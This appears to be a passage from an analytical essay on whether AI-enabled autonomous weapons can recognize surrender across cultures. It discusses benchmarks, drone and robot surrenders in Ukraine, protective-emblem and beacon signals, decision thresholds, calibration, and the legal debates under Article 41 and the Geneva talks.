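A model with no knowledge of gift customs in Japan might still recognize surrender well. Raised hands appear in many films and news photographs, so they are probably far more common in training data than most points of etiquette. The tests are more informative about unfamiliar signs, such as sitting beside a rifle, because a model would again have to detect the relevant detail and interpret it according to local custom.

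People in a country can determine whether a gesture is offensive there, but their answers cannot settle whether a surrendering soldier was legally protected. Good scores on etiquette would therefore not show that a model could apply Article 41.

Both MC-SIGNS and NormViz name the country in the question, which makes the task easier than it would be in a war. A recognizer may have no information on whether the men it is classifying are regular soldiers, local militia or foreign volunteers. Even correct information about their country may not be enough, since a conscript and a guerrilla from the same place can have learned different ways to surrender. A model with complete and accurate data on every army's customs would still make mistakes if it assigned a man to the wrong army.

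Both tests also use still images, but surrender has to continue over time. A photograph can show a man with his hands up but not whether he obeys the next order. Video does not easily solve this. *VideoNorms* (2025) tested open models on social norms in American and Chinese videos and found that they had more difficulty citing non-verbal evidence than verbal. Larger models did no better. At the distances common in battle, speech may not be intelligible, leaving only non-verbal evidence.

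A search of research preprints found no public benchmark for recognizing surrender, though one may exist elsewhere and armed forces may have their own. Devitt and colleagues list "basic signs of surrender" among the things AI could learn to identify, but their worked example detects red crosses on tents and trucks. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes training a classifier on ordinary and infrared images to recognize people who are actively fighting and to treat everyone else as protected. That would spare a surrendering soldier whatever sign he used, unless the classifier mistook his rifle for evidence of fighting. It would also spare soldiers who were resting or retreating, whom the law allows an enemy to attack. The proposal describes the data developers would need but does not test a system.

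A benchmark for surrender could combine the designs of the two cultural tests. NormViz changes the picture but not the country, to test whether a model can detect the detail that matters. A surrender version could use two pictures of the same kneeling man, one with his rifle beside him and one with it well out of reach. In MC-SIGNS, the gesture stays the same while the country changes, which tests whether a model can account for differences in meaning. A surrender version could pair one picture of a white flag with two accounts of who is carrying it, a trapped infantry unit or a Taliban patrol. A model would have to answer correctly in both cases to score.

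*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) suggests a way to check whether a model relies on the background to recognize an action. It uses videos that show a person performing one action against the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Researchers could likewise test a model on footage edited to show a surrendering soldier without the guards and vehicles that usually surround prisoners in the news.

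The test should also use different people from the training data. *SICAGE* (2026), a study of how speakers from four countries gesture, warns that a model can appear to have learned a culture when it has only learned the habits of individual speakers. If the same ten actors played the militia in both the training and test clips, a recognizer could pass the test just by learning how those ten men kneel.

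## Surrender to unmanned systems and signals made for machines

Soldiers have surrendered to unmanned aircraft since at least 1991 and to ground robots since 2025. In every account detailed enough to tell, a person watching through the machine's camera recognized the surrender. Most software that looks for protected people is still at the demonstration stage, and most signals that a machine could receive directly have only been proposed.

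### Surrendering to a drone

During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri used small Pioneer drones to find targets for its guns. One was checking damage from a bombardment of Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, when several Iraqi soldiers "signaled their intention to surrender to the aircraft during a low pass", according to an article that Jasutis and colleagues quote. Coalition troops landed on the island and took the men prisoner. The article does not describe the signal. The Pioneer apparently could not reply, so the Iraqis could not tell whether anyone had understood them.

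Ukraine has since turned this kind of improvised exchange into a procedure. Its "I Want to Live" project runs a hotline for Russian soldiers, and Ukrainian drones with loudspeakers fly over Russian positions playing a recorded invitation to surrender, in Russian and Ukrainian. Jasutis and colleagues describe the steps. A soldier contacts the hotline, whose staff take his details and send him coordinates and instructions. He goes to the agreed place, waits until he and the drone are in view of each other, and raises his hands. The operator acknowledges the surrender by moving the drone up and down, then flies it slowly ahead of him until he reaches Ukrainian troops. If he loses sight of the drone, he has to wait for another. He has to arrive on time because these drones cannot stay in the air for long.

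Only the raised hands are an old sign. The up-and-down movement is a new convention, which the drone's operator uses to tell the soldier that someone has accepted his surrender. Guiding him to Ukrainian lines also answers a military lawyer's objection in the Apache incident of 2007 that an aircraft cannot take prisoners.

The call to the hotline may help more than either gesture, because an operator who expects a man to surrender at a particular place and time needs much less evidence from the picture. When a soldier who has not called raises his hands to a passing attack drone, the operator must judge from the picture alone and may be seconds from striking him.

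The procedure is not yet a convention in Lewis's sense, because only one side wrote it and Russian commanders have a strong incentive to keep their soldiers from learning it. Russia has used drones to send Ukrainian soldiers text messages urging them to lay down their arms, but that does not mean the two armies share a procedure.

### How well the instructions worked

Jasutis and colleagues call the scheme a great success. Their figures come from the project's own spokesperson, who said in January 2023 that the hotline had received 200 to 300 calls a day since September and that requests to surrender through all channels exceeded 4,000. The two figures must measure different things, since even 200 calls a day from the end of September would total about 19,000. Neither figure shows how many soldiers reached Ukrainian custody, how many of those followed a drone, or how many died on the way.

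Later reports give the number of surrenders but not the number of attempts. Baumann-Rüster (2026), in *Neue Demütigung für Wladimir Putin*, cites a former Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who said that about 100 Russians had surrendered to drones during the previous winter. United24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, put the number at more than 100. The two figures probably share an official source. Neither shows how safe the procedure was, because 100 successes would make it fairly safe if 110 soldiers had tried but extremely dangerous if 400 had.

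Some of these soldiers had not arranged to surrender. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Nine Russians surrender to drone with loudspeaker operated by Ukrainian paratroopers* (2025), nine men surrendered near Pokrovsk after a brigade spent several days destroying positions and wearing down the infantry. The loudspeaker gave them a way to surrender, but it is impossible to say how many would have done so without the attacks. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drone forces two Russian soldiers to surrender in Donetsk region* (2025) reports that two more surrendered to a reconnaissance platoon's drone in June 2025.

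Ukraine also has a strong reason to accept surrenders, because it can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers. In the simple model of feigned surrender, the prospect of an exchange raises the gain from honouring a sign of surrender, and using a drone lowers the loss if the sign is false. An army that had the same drones but did not want prisoners might have a much worse record of accepting surrenders.

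### Ground robots

On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its ground robots. The Kyiv Independent's *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops using only drones* (2025) attributes the claim to the brigade, and the other reports seem to rely on it too. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* says drone and robot operators forced the surrender and infantry entered the position only afterwards.

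Accounts of how the two sides communicated differ. In the brigade's statement, quoted by Gwara Media, a robot was approaching a wrecked dugout when the Russians announced that they were surrendering to avoid being blown up. They had written "We want to surrender" on a piece of paper. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a robot that fired a rocket and then broadcast an order to surrender or die, after which 17 Russians came out with their hands up. The two accounts could describe different moments. In both, an aerial drone then led the prisoners to Ukrainian lines.

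The sheet of paper is an example of the "any other suitable" sign that the law allows. It worked because the person viewing the image could read Russian and the image was clear enough. A program trained to detect raised hands would not have checked a sheet of paper for a message.

In January 2026, three more Russians surrendered to a robot near Lyman. According to United24 Media, the robot's manufacturer, DevDroid, says the remotely controlled robot guided them until Ukrainian troops took them into custody. President Volodymyr Zelensky has also said that unmanned systems alone took an enemy position whose occupants surrendered. As 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* points out, he did not specify the operation, so his statement may not describe a new case.

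The largest claim concerns Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Donetsk region. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, reported on 2 October that Ukraine had dropped robots behind Russian lines and used old armoured personnel carriers packed with explosives. Kyiv said the operation led to the capture of more than 250 Russians. The robots were remote-controlled, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026).

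The 250 should not all be counted as surrenders to robots. The operation lasted from March to October and also involved crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power*, calls it "a classic combined arms op, with a robotic twist". In a video released by the Ukrainian army corps, some prisoners say they had run out of supplies, eaten bark and grass, and drunk from puddles. They were speaking in captivity, and nobody has independently verified the footage, but hunger is at least as plausible a reason for surrendering as the robots. The reports do not explain what signs the men gave or who saw them first.

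### What these surrenders leave untested

People read the signs in these cases, so the cases are evidence about remote human observers, not machine recognizers. They show that an operator can identify a surrender through a camera, at least when there is time and the person surrendering cooperates. A drone may give its operator a better view than a rifleman has. An operator code-named Mayak told NBC News, in remarks that Baumann-Rüster repeats, that the camera shows Russian soldiers' faces and breathing, and that operators can see their fear.

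The cases provide little evidence about cultural differences, because many Ukrainians speak Russian and the two armies inherited much of their training from the same Soviet source. An operator who can read fear on a Russian face might do worse with someone from a less familiar culture. In one experiment, most of the Trobriand adolescents interpreted a gasping face, which Western viewers usually associate with fear, as a threat.

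The published cases are also nearly all successes that the capturing side chose to announce, but some footage shows failures. In *A next-generation protective emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024) collected eight pictures from YouTube that drones had taken just before dropping explosives on soldiers. They consider that five show people protected by law, including wounded men, two medics with a stretcher, and a soldier giving first aid. A clear view from above did not protect them, either because the operators misread the scene or because they did not care.

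The labels on those pictures are uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, describes what appears to be the same set as including "wounded or dead persons". Whether a person is wounded or dead matters for training data because attacking a wounded person is a war crime, but a still picture may not show which they are.

### Software that looks for protection

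Devitt and colleagues describe two kinds of ethical software for weapons. "MaxAI" would judge everything that law and ethics permit or require, including when to kill. "MinAI" would only identify what a weapon must not attack, by recognizing such things as protective emblems, protected places and basic signs of surrender. They consider MaxAI a distant prospect and MinAI partly achievable now.

Their demonstration uses Faster R-CNN, a widely used program for finding objects in images. It proposes regions of a picture that may contain an object, then labels each region and adjusts the box around it. In video of a mobile military hospital, it drew boxes around tents and trucks and smaller boxes around the red crosses on them. A simple rule can then combine these results by classifying a tent as carrying a red cross if a cross lies inside the tent's box.

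Two Australian companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, tested the same approach on surrender. The published examples show a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands and a rifle lying apart from them. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software could also track a person dropping a gun and raising their hands. This is better than judging single frames because it records where the weapon went.

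The paper gives three examples but no figures for missed surrenders or false readings, and none of the examples shows an unfamiliar sign. A program could produce all three pictures and still miss every soldier who surrendered with an unfamiliar sign, such as sitting beside his rifle.

The Australian company Athena AI markets software to help drone operators identify protected people and objects. To judge how well the software works, a buyer would need to know how many surrendering people it missed in testing, out of how many, and whether the test included armies and sensors that were absent from its training data.

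#### Two chances to notice

Devitt and colleagues see such software as a safeguard against human error. In their scheme, an attack on a protected person goes ahead only if the operator and the software both fail to recognize the protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators miss 10 of every 100 surrenders and the software misses 30. If their errors are independent, both will miss only three. False readings will also increase. If operators wrongly call off 2% of lawful attacks and the software 5%, together they will wrongly call off 6.9%.

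It is generous to assume that the software's errors would be independent of the operators'. If a red cross doesn't show up on the pilot's infrared camera, a program using the same picture can't detect it either, and a program trained by the pilot's own army may recognize the enemy's customs no better than the pilot does. If the software missed the same ten surrenders as the operators, it would save nobody.

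The scheme also assumes that the software can stop an attack on its own. But Devitt and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that humans can override the AI's recommendations. This would weaken the safeguard where soldiers expect deceit. The Israeli soldiers who shot three hostages in Gaza, for example, might well have overridden a correct warning about a white cloth.

Hinck and colleagues propose a classifier that would judge people by posture, injuries and surroundings. They suggest collecting training examples from internet videos, video games and films. Games and films could supply scenes that are rare in real footage, but their characters surrender the way a director or designer imagines it, usually with their hands up. Adding thousands of such scenes could make the classifier rely more on raised hands to recognize surrender, a shortcut developers need to avoid.

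### Signals that a machine can receive

Engineers could give people a signal that a machine cannot easily misinterpret, instead of teaching the machine to interpret people. The Whiteflag protocol is an open standard for sending digital messages of this kind. It has fixed message types for protected sites, emergencies, dangers, requests and other matters, and its protective signs include a white flag. Users record the messages on a blockchain, a shared database with many copies that is very hard to alter. A sender can encrypt a message so that only trusted parties can read it, and recipients can check who sent it.

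Whiteflag has reached level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness. According to Devitt and colleagues, one of whom helped develop it, this means it works technically and its functions seem useful, but it still needs operational testing. Its test data are stored on a trial version of a public blockchain. Nobody has yet shown that a message sent under fire would reach an attacking crew in time.

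Devitt and colleagues think that beacons or text messages on such a network might have saved Iraqi soldiers whose trenches American forces filled in during 1991. This is plausible for men who had decided to surrender hours before the assault, but much less so for those who decided as the ploughs arrived, because the message would have had to get through, identify their stretch of trench and stop a moving column. A verified message also proves only who sent it, and someone planning an ambush could send one from a genuine account.

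Sparrow, too, discusses "surrender beacons", devices that would signal surrender in a form an autonomous weapon could detect. A beacon would remove the need to interpret gestures. But a soldier would need to have a working one when he decided to surrender, and an army that wanted its soldiers to keep fighting would be unlikely to issue them.

The ICRC's digital emblem would mark the computers and data of medical and humanitarian organizations as legally protected, so that someone attacking a network could recognize them, but it would not help a drone identify a wounded soldier.

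#### A red cross on several frequencies

The cross-frequency emblem is meant to make protection visible to radar, radio and infrared sensors as well as to the eye. Hinck and colleagues describe how it would work for a hospital. A beacon transmits the hospital's position and a secure code by radar. An approaching weapon determines its own position by satellite and checks a database to see whether a protected site is registered there and whether the code is genuine. It then sends a radio query to an RFID tag at the hospital, a chip with an antenna that can reply. If the tag replies, the weapon breaks off its attack. The first signal might arrive up to 30 seconds before a missile does, which could also give people inside some time to leave.

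Each check makes misuse harder but also makes it more likely that a weapon will fail to recognize a real hospital. If the radar signal, the database and the tag each worked 95% of the time, independently, all three would work 86% of the time, so a weapon that required all three would fail to recognize about 14 of every 100 real hospitals. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a person could decide in unclear cases, but a weapon that has lost contact with the database may also have lost contact with its operator.

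The exchange does not work for people on the move. A medic cannot carry a radar beacon, and a database cannot list a fixed position for someone who is surrendering. Hinck and colleagues propose tagging weapons instead. An attacking system would treat anyone without a tagged weapon as protected.

Under this scheme, a missing signal would protect a person instead of exposing them to attack. A farmer, an unconscious soldier and a man who had thrown his rifle away would all be safe without knowing any convention, which is close to the legal presumption in favour of civilians. However, manufacturers would have to tag every weapon they made, and armies would have to retrofit old ones. Soldiers would have a strong motive to remove the tags, which would reveal their positions to the enemy. A militia with untagged rifles would be immune from attack, and its opponents would probably soon stop honouring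 the system.

The tag would also fail to identify someone who surrendered with his weapon still beside him. For such cases, Hinck and colleagues suggest training software to recognize unusual patterns of movement, and cite a study that detected abnormal behaviour among elderly people at home. That study could model each person's normal habits, but an army would have no comparable knowledge of an enemy conscript it was seeing for the first time.

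### When the signal is missing

A standard signal removes cultural variation in surrender among people who know it and can display it. Two armies with completely different ways of surrendering could both use the same beacon. But introducing the signal can make surrender harder for people who don't know it or can't display it.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in view are surrendering. With no standard signal and no other evidence, each person has a 10% chance of being one of them. If 60 of the 100 display a new signal and nobody else does, 40 of the 940 people without it are surrendering, or 4.3%. If 95 display it, only five of the other 905 are surrendering, or 0.6%. A well-calibrated program would therefore rate people without the signal as less likely to be surrendering as more people adopted it. The five who surrender without it might be sitting beside their rifles, just as they would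 have done before the signal existed, and be in more danger as a result.

A soldier without the signal is likely to be one whose phone is dead or was confiscated by a commander, who cannot read the instructions, or who belongs to a militia that nobody consulted. The wounded would often be among them. Some of these people are also the least likely to use gestures that a foreign army recognizes, so both the signal and gestures could fail them.

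The law does not treat a missing signal as evidence against protection. A developer could respect this by counting the signal in favour of protection and ignoring its absence. This would have to be an explicit rule, because a program trained to predict surrender accurately would otherwise learn to use the absence too.

#### Abuse and trust

A signal that stops a weapon automatically is more useful for deception than a painted red cross, which a person can look at and doubt. Misuse would also be harder to discover. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* points out that a drone might turn away from a marked site without its operators knowing, so nobody would check whether the marking was legitimate. An attacker could also interfere with a genuine signal, or ignore one and blame faulty software.

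Checking a signal against other evidence helps, but it can also harm people who use the signal honestly. Devitt and colleagues suggest that good software would detect the contradiction if a tank displayed a red cross. But armies use some armoured vehicle models for both combat and medical units. Hinck and colleagues show two British vehicles of the same model, one of them an ambulance that differs mainly in its small emblems. Software that gave more weight to the silhouette than to the emblem could classify a real ambulance as a fraud.

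Existing law covers only part of the problem. A soldier who feigns surrender only to make a drone fly away might not violate Article 37's ban on perfidy, because he may not have killed, injured or captured anyone. It is also unclear whether deceiving a machine counts as inviting an enemy's trust. Devitt and colleagues accept that the law may need new restrictions.

Authentication would deter some abuse. Whiteflag uses a blockchain for this, while *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* favors digital certificates, with a neutral body such as the ICRC in charge. Web browsers use the same method to check that a site is genuine. A central authority seems more practical, because opposing governments would have to agree on the rules under either system and a blockchain would only make those rules harder to change. The central authority could also cancel the certificate of anyone who misused the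 emblem.

The preprint goes further and would let the authority revoke every emblem that an offending faction uses. That would be an effective threat against commanders, but it would also take the signal away from honest medics and their patients. They would still be legally entitled to protection, and weapons would again have to recognize them without the emblem.

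## How certain a machine must be, and what it should do in doubt

When people carry no emblem or beacon, a weapon has to classify them by their behavior, and it will sometimes be wrong, as soldiers are. Setting an acceptable error rate is partly a moral problem and partly a mathematical one.

### Three standards of reliability

Sparrow describes three standards that an army might apply before using such a weapon. The most lenient requires the weapon to recognize surrender about as well as soldiers do in the field. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended this standard for telling combatants from everyone else, and Sparrow extends the reasoning to surrender. Suppose soldiers overlook ten of every 100 surrenders and a machine overlooks eight. Replacing the soldiers would save two people whom the army would kill if it waited for a better machine. Anyone who thinks the laws of war exist to reduce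 suffering has good reason to accept this standard.

A stricter standard compares the machine with soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether an enemy has surrendered. Real soldiers are sometimes careless, and some do not try. Sparrow thinks people who see protection as a right should demand at least this standard, because an army owes someone who surrenders the same care whether it sends a soldier or a robot.

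The strictest standard is near-perfection. A careful soldier who fires at someone whose surrender he missed may deserve no blame, but on this view he has still broken an absolute duty. People make allowances for him because human eyesight and attention are limited, but Sparrow sees no obvious limit on how well a machine could perform. He admits this argument is more contentious. He says "near" perfection because no record of success can prove that a system will never fail.

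Sparrow does not choose between them. The careful soldier seems the best benchmark, partly because it is closest to the words "should be recognized" in Article 41. A standard based on actual soldiers is impractical because no army counts the surrenders its soldiers overlook, so nobody knows what figure a machine would have to match. That standard would also be very low in a war like Sri Lanka's, where soldiers reportedly shot Tamil Tigers on sight.

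Near-perfect recognition is hard to demonstrate. If a machine recognizes 300 surrenders in a row, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of surrenders like those in the test. Showing that it misses fewer than 0.1% would take about 3,000 in a row, and doing so separately for ten armies' customs would take about 30,000 in total. Each of the three standards also needs a limit on how often the machine wrongly detects surrender, since a weapon that never fired would pass them all.

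The risk also depends on how long a weapon operates alone. Sparrow gives the example of a heavy torpedo that can run for up to 40 minutes, during which the target ship's crew might surrender. He would call their deaths a tragedy but not a crime, provided they had given no sign of surrender at launch. He describes such a weapon as on a "tight leash". An unmanned submarine that hunts for any warship across a wide area is on a "long leash", and the person who launches it cannot know which of its future targets will have surrendered by the time it finds them. If 5% of the ships it finds have surrendered, and it fails to recognize 30% of surrenders, it will attack 1.5% of the ships it finds despite their surrender.

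Some people would accept 1.5% as a reasonable risk. Sparrow questions whether such a forecast is enough, because nobody has looked at the particular ship to see whether it has surrendered. He also asks whether the ban on denying quarter requires an army to preserve the enemy's chance to surrender or only forbids deliberately removing it. Letting a machine operate with little human oversight is much harder to defend if the army must preserve that chance.

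### When a probability is high enough

A program that produces probabilities needs a rule for acting on them. Let *p* be the probability that the person in view is protected. Firing does harm only if the person is protected, so its average cost is *p* × *C*(attack), where *C*(attack) is the cost of attacking someone who has surrendered. Holding fire has a cost only if the person is a lawful target, so its average cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*(hold), where *C*(hold) is the cost of wrongly holding back. Holding fire is the less costly choice when

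*p* > *C*(hold) / (*C*(hold) + *C*(attack))

If attacking someone who has surrendered is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding back, the weapon should hold fire whenever the chance that a person has surrendered is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. It should therefore spare a person who is 95% likely to be a lawful target.

In the invented example of cultures A and B, a person without raised hands has a 0.2% chance of surrendering in A and a 6.9% chance in B. The rule therefore forbids attacking the person in B but allows attacking the person in A, although the two may look identical. A program that mistook B for A would treat all 870 people in B without raised hands as targets, including the 60 who were surrendering.

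Identifying the culture correctly can matter more than knowing exactly how much worse one error is than the other. Under the rule, the machine spares the person in B if attacking a surrendering person is more than 13.5 times as bad as wrongly holding back, and spares the person in A only if it is more than 441 times as bad. Two officers who set the ratio at 20 and 400 would both spare the person in B but not the person in A. Mistaking one culture for the other would reverse the decision at either ratio.

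If the program assigns equal probability to A and B, the chance that someone without raised hands is surrendering is 3.5%, which is below the threshold. The rule would require it to hold fire only if the probability that the unit came from B were at least 68%. If the program learns that one member of the unit has already surrendered without raising his hands, the chance for the next man without raised hands rises to 6.7%, which is high enough for the program to hold fire.

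An army loses less by holding back when it risks a drone instead of a rifleman, unless the target is about to attack somebody else. If wrongly holding back did only a tenth as much harm, wrongly attacking would be 200 times as harmful by comparison, instead of 20, and the threshold for sparing someone would fall to about 0.5%. An unmanned weapon should therefore usually spare people on weaker evidence than a soldier would need.

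### The objection to putting a price on surrender

Many people would reject the calculation because it assigns a value to a life. The ICRC has a related objection, that deciding whether someone is protected requires qualitative judgment that depends on context. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, states that such judgments "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values" for a weapon's target profile, the general description of what it may strike.

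Any threshold for holding fire implies a judgment about how much worse it is to kill a surrendering soldier than to let a lawful target go, even if the developer refuses to state one. If the machine holds fire only when the probability of surrender is at least 50%, the developer has treated the two errors as equally bad. A threshold of 10% implies that killing the surrendering soldier is nine times as bad, and 1% implies that it is 99 times as bad. It is better for someone to choose that ratio openly and defend it than for an engineer to accept the default setting.

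The objection is stronger when the formula is used as permission to kill. In A, it would allow an attack on all 884 people without raised hands, two of whom are surrendering, and their right to be spared does not depend on how many lawful targets surround them. But an army cannot avoid every such risk, because a soldier who had to be certain could never fire. A sensible compromise is to use the threshold only as a reason to hold fire. Before firing, a weapon would also need positive evidence that the person was a lawful target, and a low probability of surrender would not count. This requirement matters most for civilians, whom the law presumes to be protected in case of doubt.

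### Calibration that hides a group

The threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses, and a program can be well calibrated for a whole population but badly wrong about one group within it. Suppose the program works among 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, with no information about which group each person comes from.

| | A | B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without raised hands | 884 | 870 | 1,754 |
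| Surrendering among them | 2 | 60 | 62 |
| Chance of surrender | 0.2% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

A program that gives everyone in this table a 3.5% chance of surrendering is calibrated, because 62 of 1,754 is 3.5%. If it attacks anyone whose chance is below a threshold of 4.8%, it would attack all of them. Sixty of the 62 surrendering people would come from B. An inspector who checked calibration only for the combined population would find nothing wrong.

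Developers can test calibration separately for each group, or train the program to be calibrated within many overlapping groups, which researchers call multicalibration. Both methods need labeled examples from each group, and someone has to decide which groups matter, since nationality alone is a poor guide to how people surrender. Once in use, the program must also be able to tell which group a person belongs to.

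### Conformal prediction

A method called conformal prediction seems useful even when a program's probabilities are unreliable. The program gives a set of answers that should include the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. A surrender recognizer could give "surrendering", "not surrendering" or both, and both would mean that the program could not rule out either.

To build these sets, developers measure how badly the program's scores fit the right answer on labelled examples it did not see in training. They then find a cut-off that about 95% of the examples fall within. For a new person, the program keeps every answer that fits at least as well as the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the program is poor, though a poor program will often return both answers.

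An overall guarantee of this kind can still be useless to people who surrender. If only five of every 100 people are surrendering, a program that always answered "not surrendering" would be right 95% of the time but miss every surrender. Developers should therefore set the cut-off using only confirmed cases of surrender, so that the program keeps "surrendering" among its possible answers for at least 95% of people who surrender. This takes at least 19 confirmed cases, and many more for a stable result.

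The guarantee also assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the examples. Suppose the developers used examples from A, where 98% of people who surrender raise their hands. A rule that keeps "surrendering" as a possible answer for everyone with raised hands would exceed the 95% target there. In B, the same rule would keep it for only 40% of people who surrender, and the program's output would not show the drop.

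Statisticians can correct for some kinds of distribution shift by giving more weight to the examples that most resemble the new setting. But only two of every 100 surrenders in A happened without raised hands, so developers would have very few examples to reweight, and they would also need to know how common such surrenders were in B.

Fresh examples from B would restore the guarantee. Conformal prediction could then show that the program lacks the evidence to decide, but it could not supply that evidence. If the program could detect only hands, it would have to keep "surrendering" as a possible answer for everyone in B, whether or not their hands were raised, because 60% of surrenders there happen without raised hands.

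### Asking a person, waiting and asking for a sign

A weapon that cannot determine whether someone is surrendering can pass the decision to a person, which is called deferral. Deferral works best when that person has information the system lacks, such as how the local militia surrenders. An operator who has only the same blurred image may add little.

Sparrow points out that a weapon which asks permission only for some attacks can still mistake a surrendering person for a target and never ask. Cultural differences make this likely. If a man in B sat beside his rifle to surrender, a program trained in A would estimate a 0.2% chance that he was surrendering, which is too low to prompt a request for permission. Asking before every attack would solve this, but the weapon would then no longer be autonomous as the American military defines the term. It would also be useless where the enemy had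 jammed communications or where the fighting was too fast for a person to decide well.

A program can also refer too many cases to its operator. If it referred all 870 people without raised hands in B to one operator, who spent 30 seconds on each, the work would take more than seven hours. An operator under that pressure might start approving whatever the program suggested.

Waiting requires no operator, and it can be worthwhile even when the threshold rule would allow an attack. Suppose there is a 3.5% chance that a person is surrendering, and wrongly holding back counts as a harm of 1 and wrongly firing as a harm of 20. Firing at once then has an expected harm of 0.035 × 20, or about 0.7. If a short delay would reveal for certain whether the person was surrendering, it would be worthwhile as long as the delay itself caused less than 0.7 in expected harm. Real delays reveal less, so they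 are worth less, but a rule that only compares firing with holding back doesn't consider waiting at all.

At Boca House in the Falklands, the British had about twenty minutes, and their machine guns covered the position. A small drone may have only a few minutes of battery left, and its target may reach cover or open fire. Holding fire also leaves the situation unresolved, because a drone can rarely take prisoners. Sparrow suggests that if nobody comes to take custody, people who have surrendered to a machine may lawfully take up arms again after a reasonable time. He worries that armies would then suspect that every surrender to a machine is a trick.

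A weapon with a loudspeaker could also ask for a further sign, such as moving away from rifles. Suppose that, among the people without raised hands in B, 80% of those surrendering obey, as do 5% of the rest, who may be playing for time. The chance of surrender rises from 6.9% to 54% for those who obey. It falls to 1.5%, below the threshold, for those who don't, who include 12 of the 60 people surrendering. These 12 may be deaf from shelling, badly wounded or unable to understand the language, as many Iraqi drivers were when American soldiers shouted at them in English.

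As with a surrender beacon, the weapon should therefore count compliance in a person's favour and treat silence as no evidence either way. It should not treat an operator's silence as evidence either. If the link fails while a case is waiting for the operator's answer, the weapon should hold fire, because a lost link is no evidence about the person on the ground.

The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions for civilians that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If an army's weapon is too fast for any of these checks, and a slower one would let a person step in before the strike, the law may require the army to choose the slower one.

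### Two readings of the law

The ICRC and Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) agree that a human carries out the attack and makes the decision when the weapon is activated, but they draw opposite conclusions from this.

The ICRC holds that commanders who activate an autonomous weapon must ensure that every strike it might make will be lawful. They can do this reasonably well for a radar station or a warship, which usually remains a military objective, but hardly for a person, who may surrender or be wounded seconds before the strike. The ICRC adds that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and one about to shoulder it could look similar to a sensor. It therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also warns that using swarms of such weapons that cannot recognize surrender might amount to denying quarter.

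Wood argues that critics have misread the law. Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so an attacker has no duty to work out secret intentions. The usual signs of surrender, such as laying down arms, also tend to leave a person unable to fight. Wood thinks machines can recognize these signs reliably and that some weapons already do. Wood also cites the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A pilot does not have to know what an infantryman in the trench would know, and a weapon with limited sensors may still be lawful for some missions.

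Wood is right that the law does not require mind-reading, and the argument works fairly well for raised hands and discarded rifles. It works less well for the white flag, which Wood lists among the recognized signs although military manuals disagree about it. It also does not cover a sign that everyone in the sender's army understands but the program does not recognize. A reasonable opponent may be someone who should have learned that sign.

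The two sides also compare autonomous weapons with different alternatives. In Wood's main example, an army can bomb a headquarters in a city, killing everyone inside, including five to ten civilians, or send in an armed drone that would mistake three to five civilians for soldiers. Wood concludes that if the bomb would be lawful, the army must prefer the drone. The argument is strong when the bomb is the real alternative, but the drone might well be worse than a team of soldiers who could accept a surrender.

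Wood's reasoning also relies on proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. As worded in Additional Protocol I, the rule covers only civilian lives and property, so a commander cannot easily use it to justify a predictable number of attacks on soldiers who have surrendered.

Wood accepts that in wars where fighters and civilians look alike, soldiers often have to hold fire until someone commits a hostile act, and that a machine could follow the same rule. Sparrow considers a similar limit, under which a weapon would attack only forces that were actively firing. It would not need to recognize any culture's signs of surrender. The main drawback for an army is that enemy troops could lawfully protect themselves by ceasing fire whenever the weapon came near. The weapon would also have to identify which person was shooting, since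 one man may keep firing while those beside him surrender.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. A group of experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on possible elements of an agreement. Its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), does not contain the words "surrender" or "hors de combat". It explicitly prohibits attacks on civilians but protects surrendering soldiers only indirectly, by requiring armies to follow the law of war when they use autonomous weapons.

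The draft also says that states should test these weapons in realistic simulations and reduce unintended bias, "including bias in data sets". A recognizer trained only on surrenders from one culture would have such bias. The draft does not set an error rate or require separate test results for different groups.

The experts revised the text several times before adopting their final report, so the December wording does not show whether the final version mentions surrender. The chair did not mention surrender when he presented the main changes on 3 September 2026, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

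The July 2026 draft may have weakened protection for people who surrender. It dropped the December draft's restriction of these weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC reads as things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked governments to restore the restriction and to ban weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It warned of the risk to surrendering combatants but still called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

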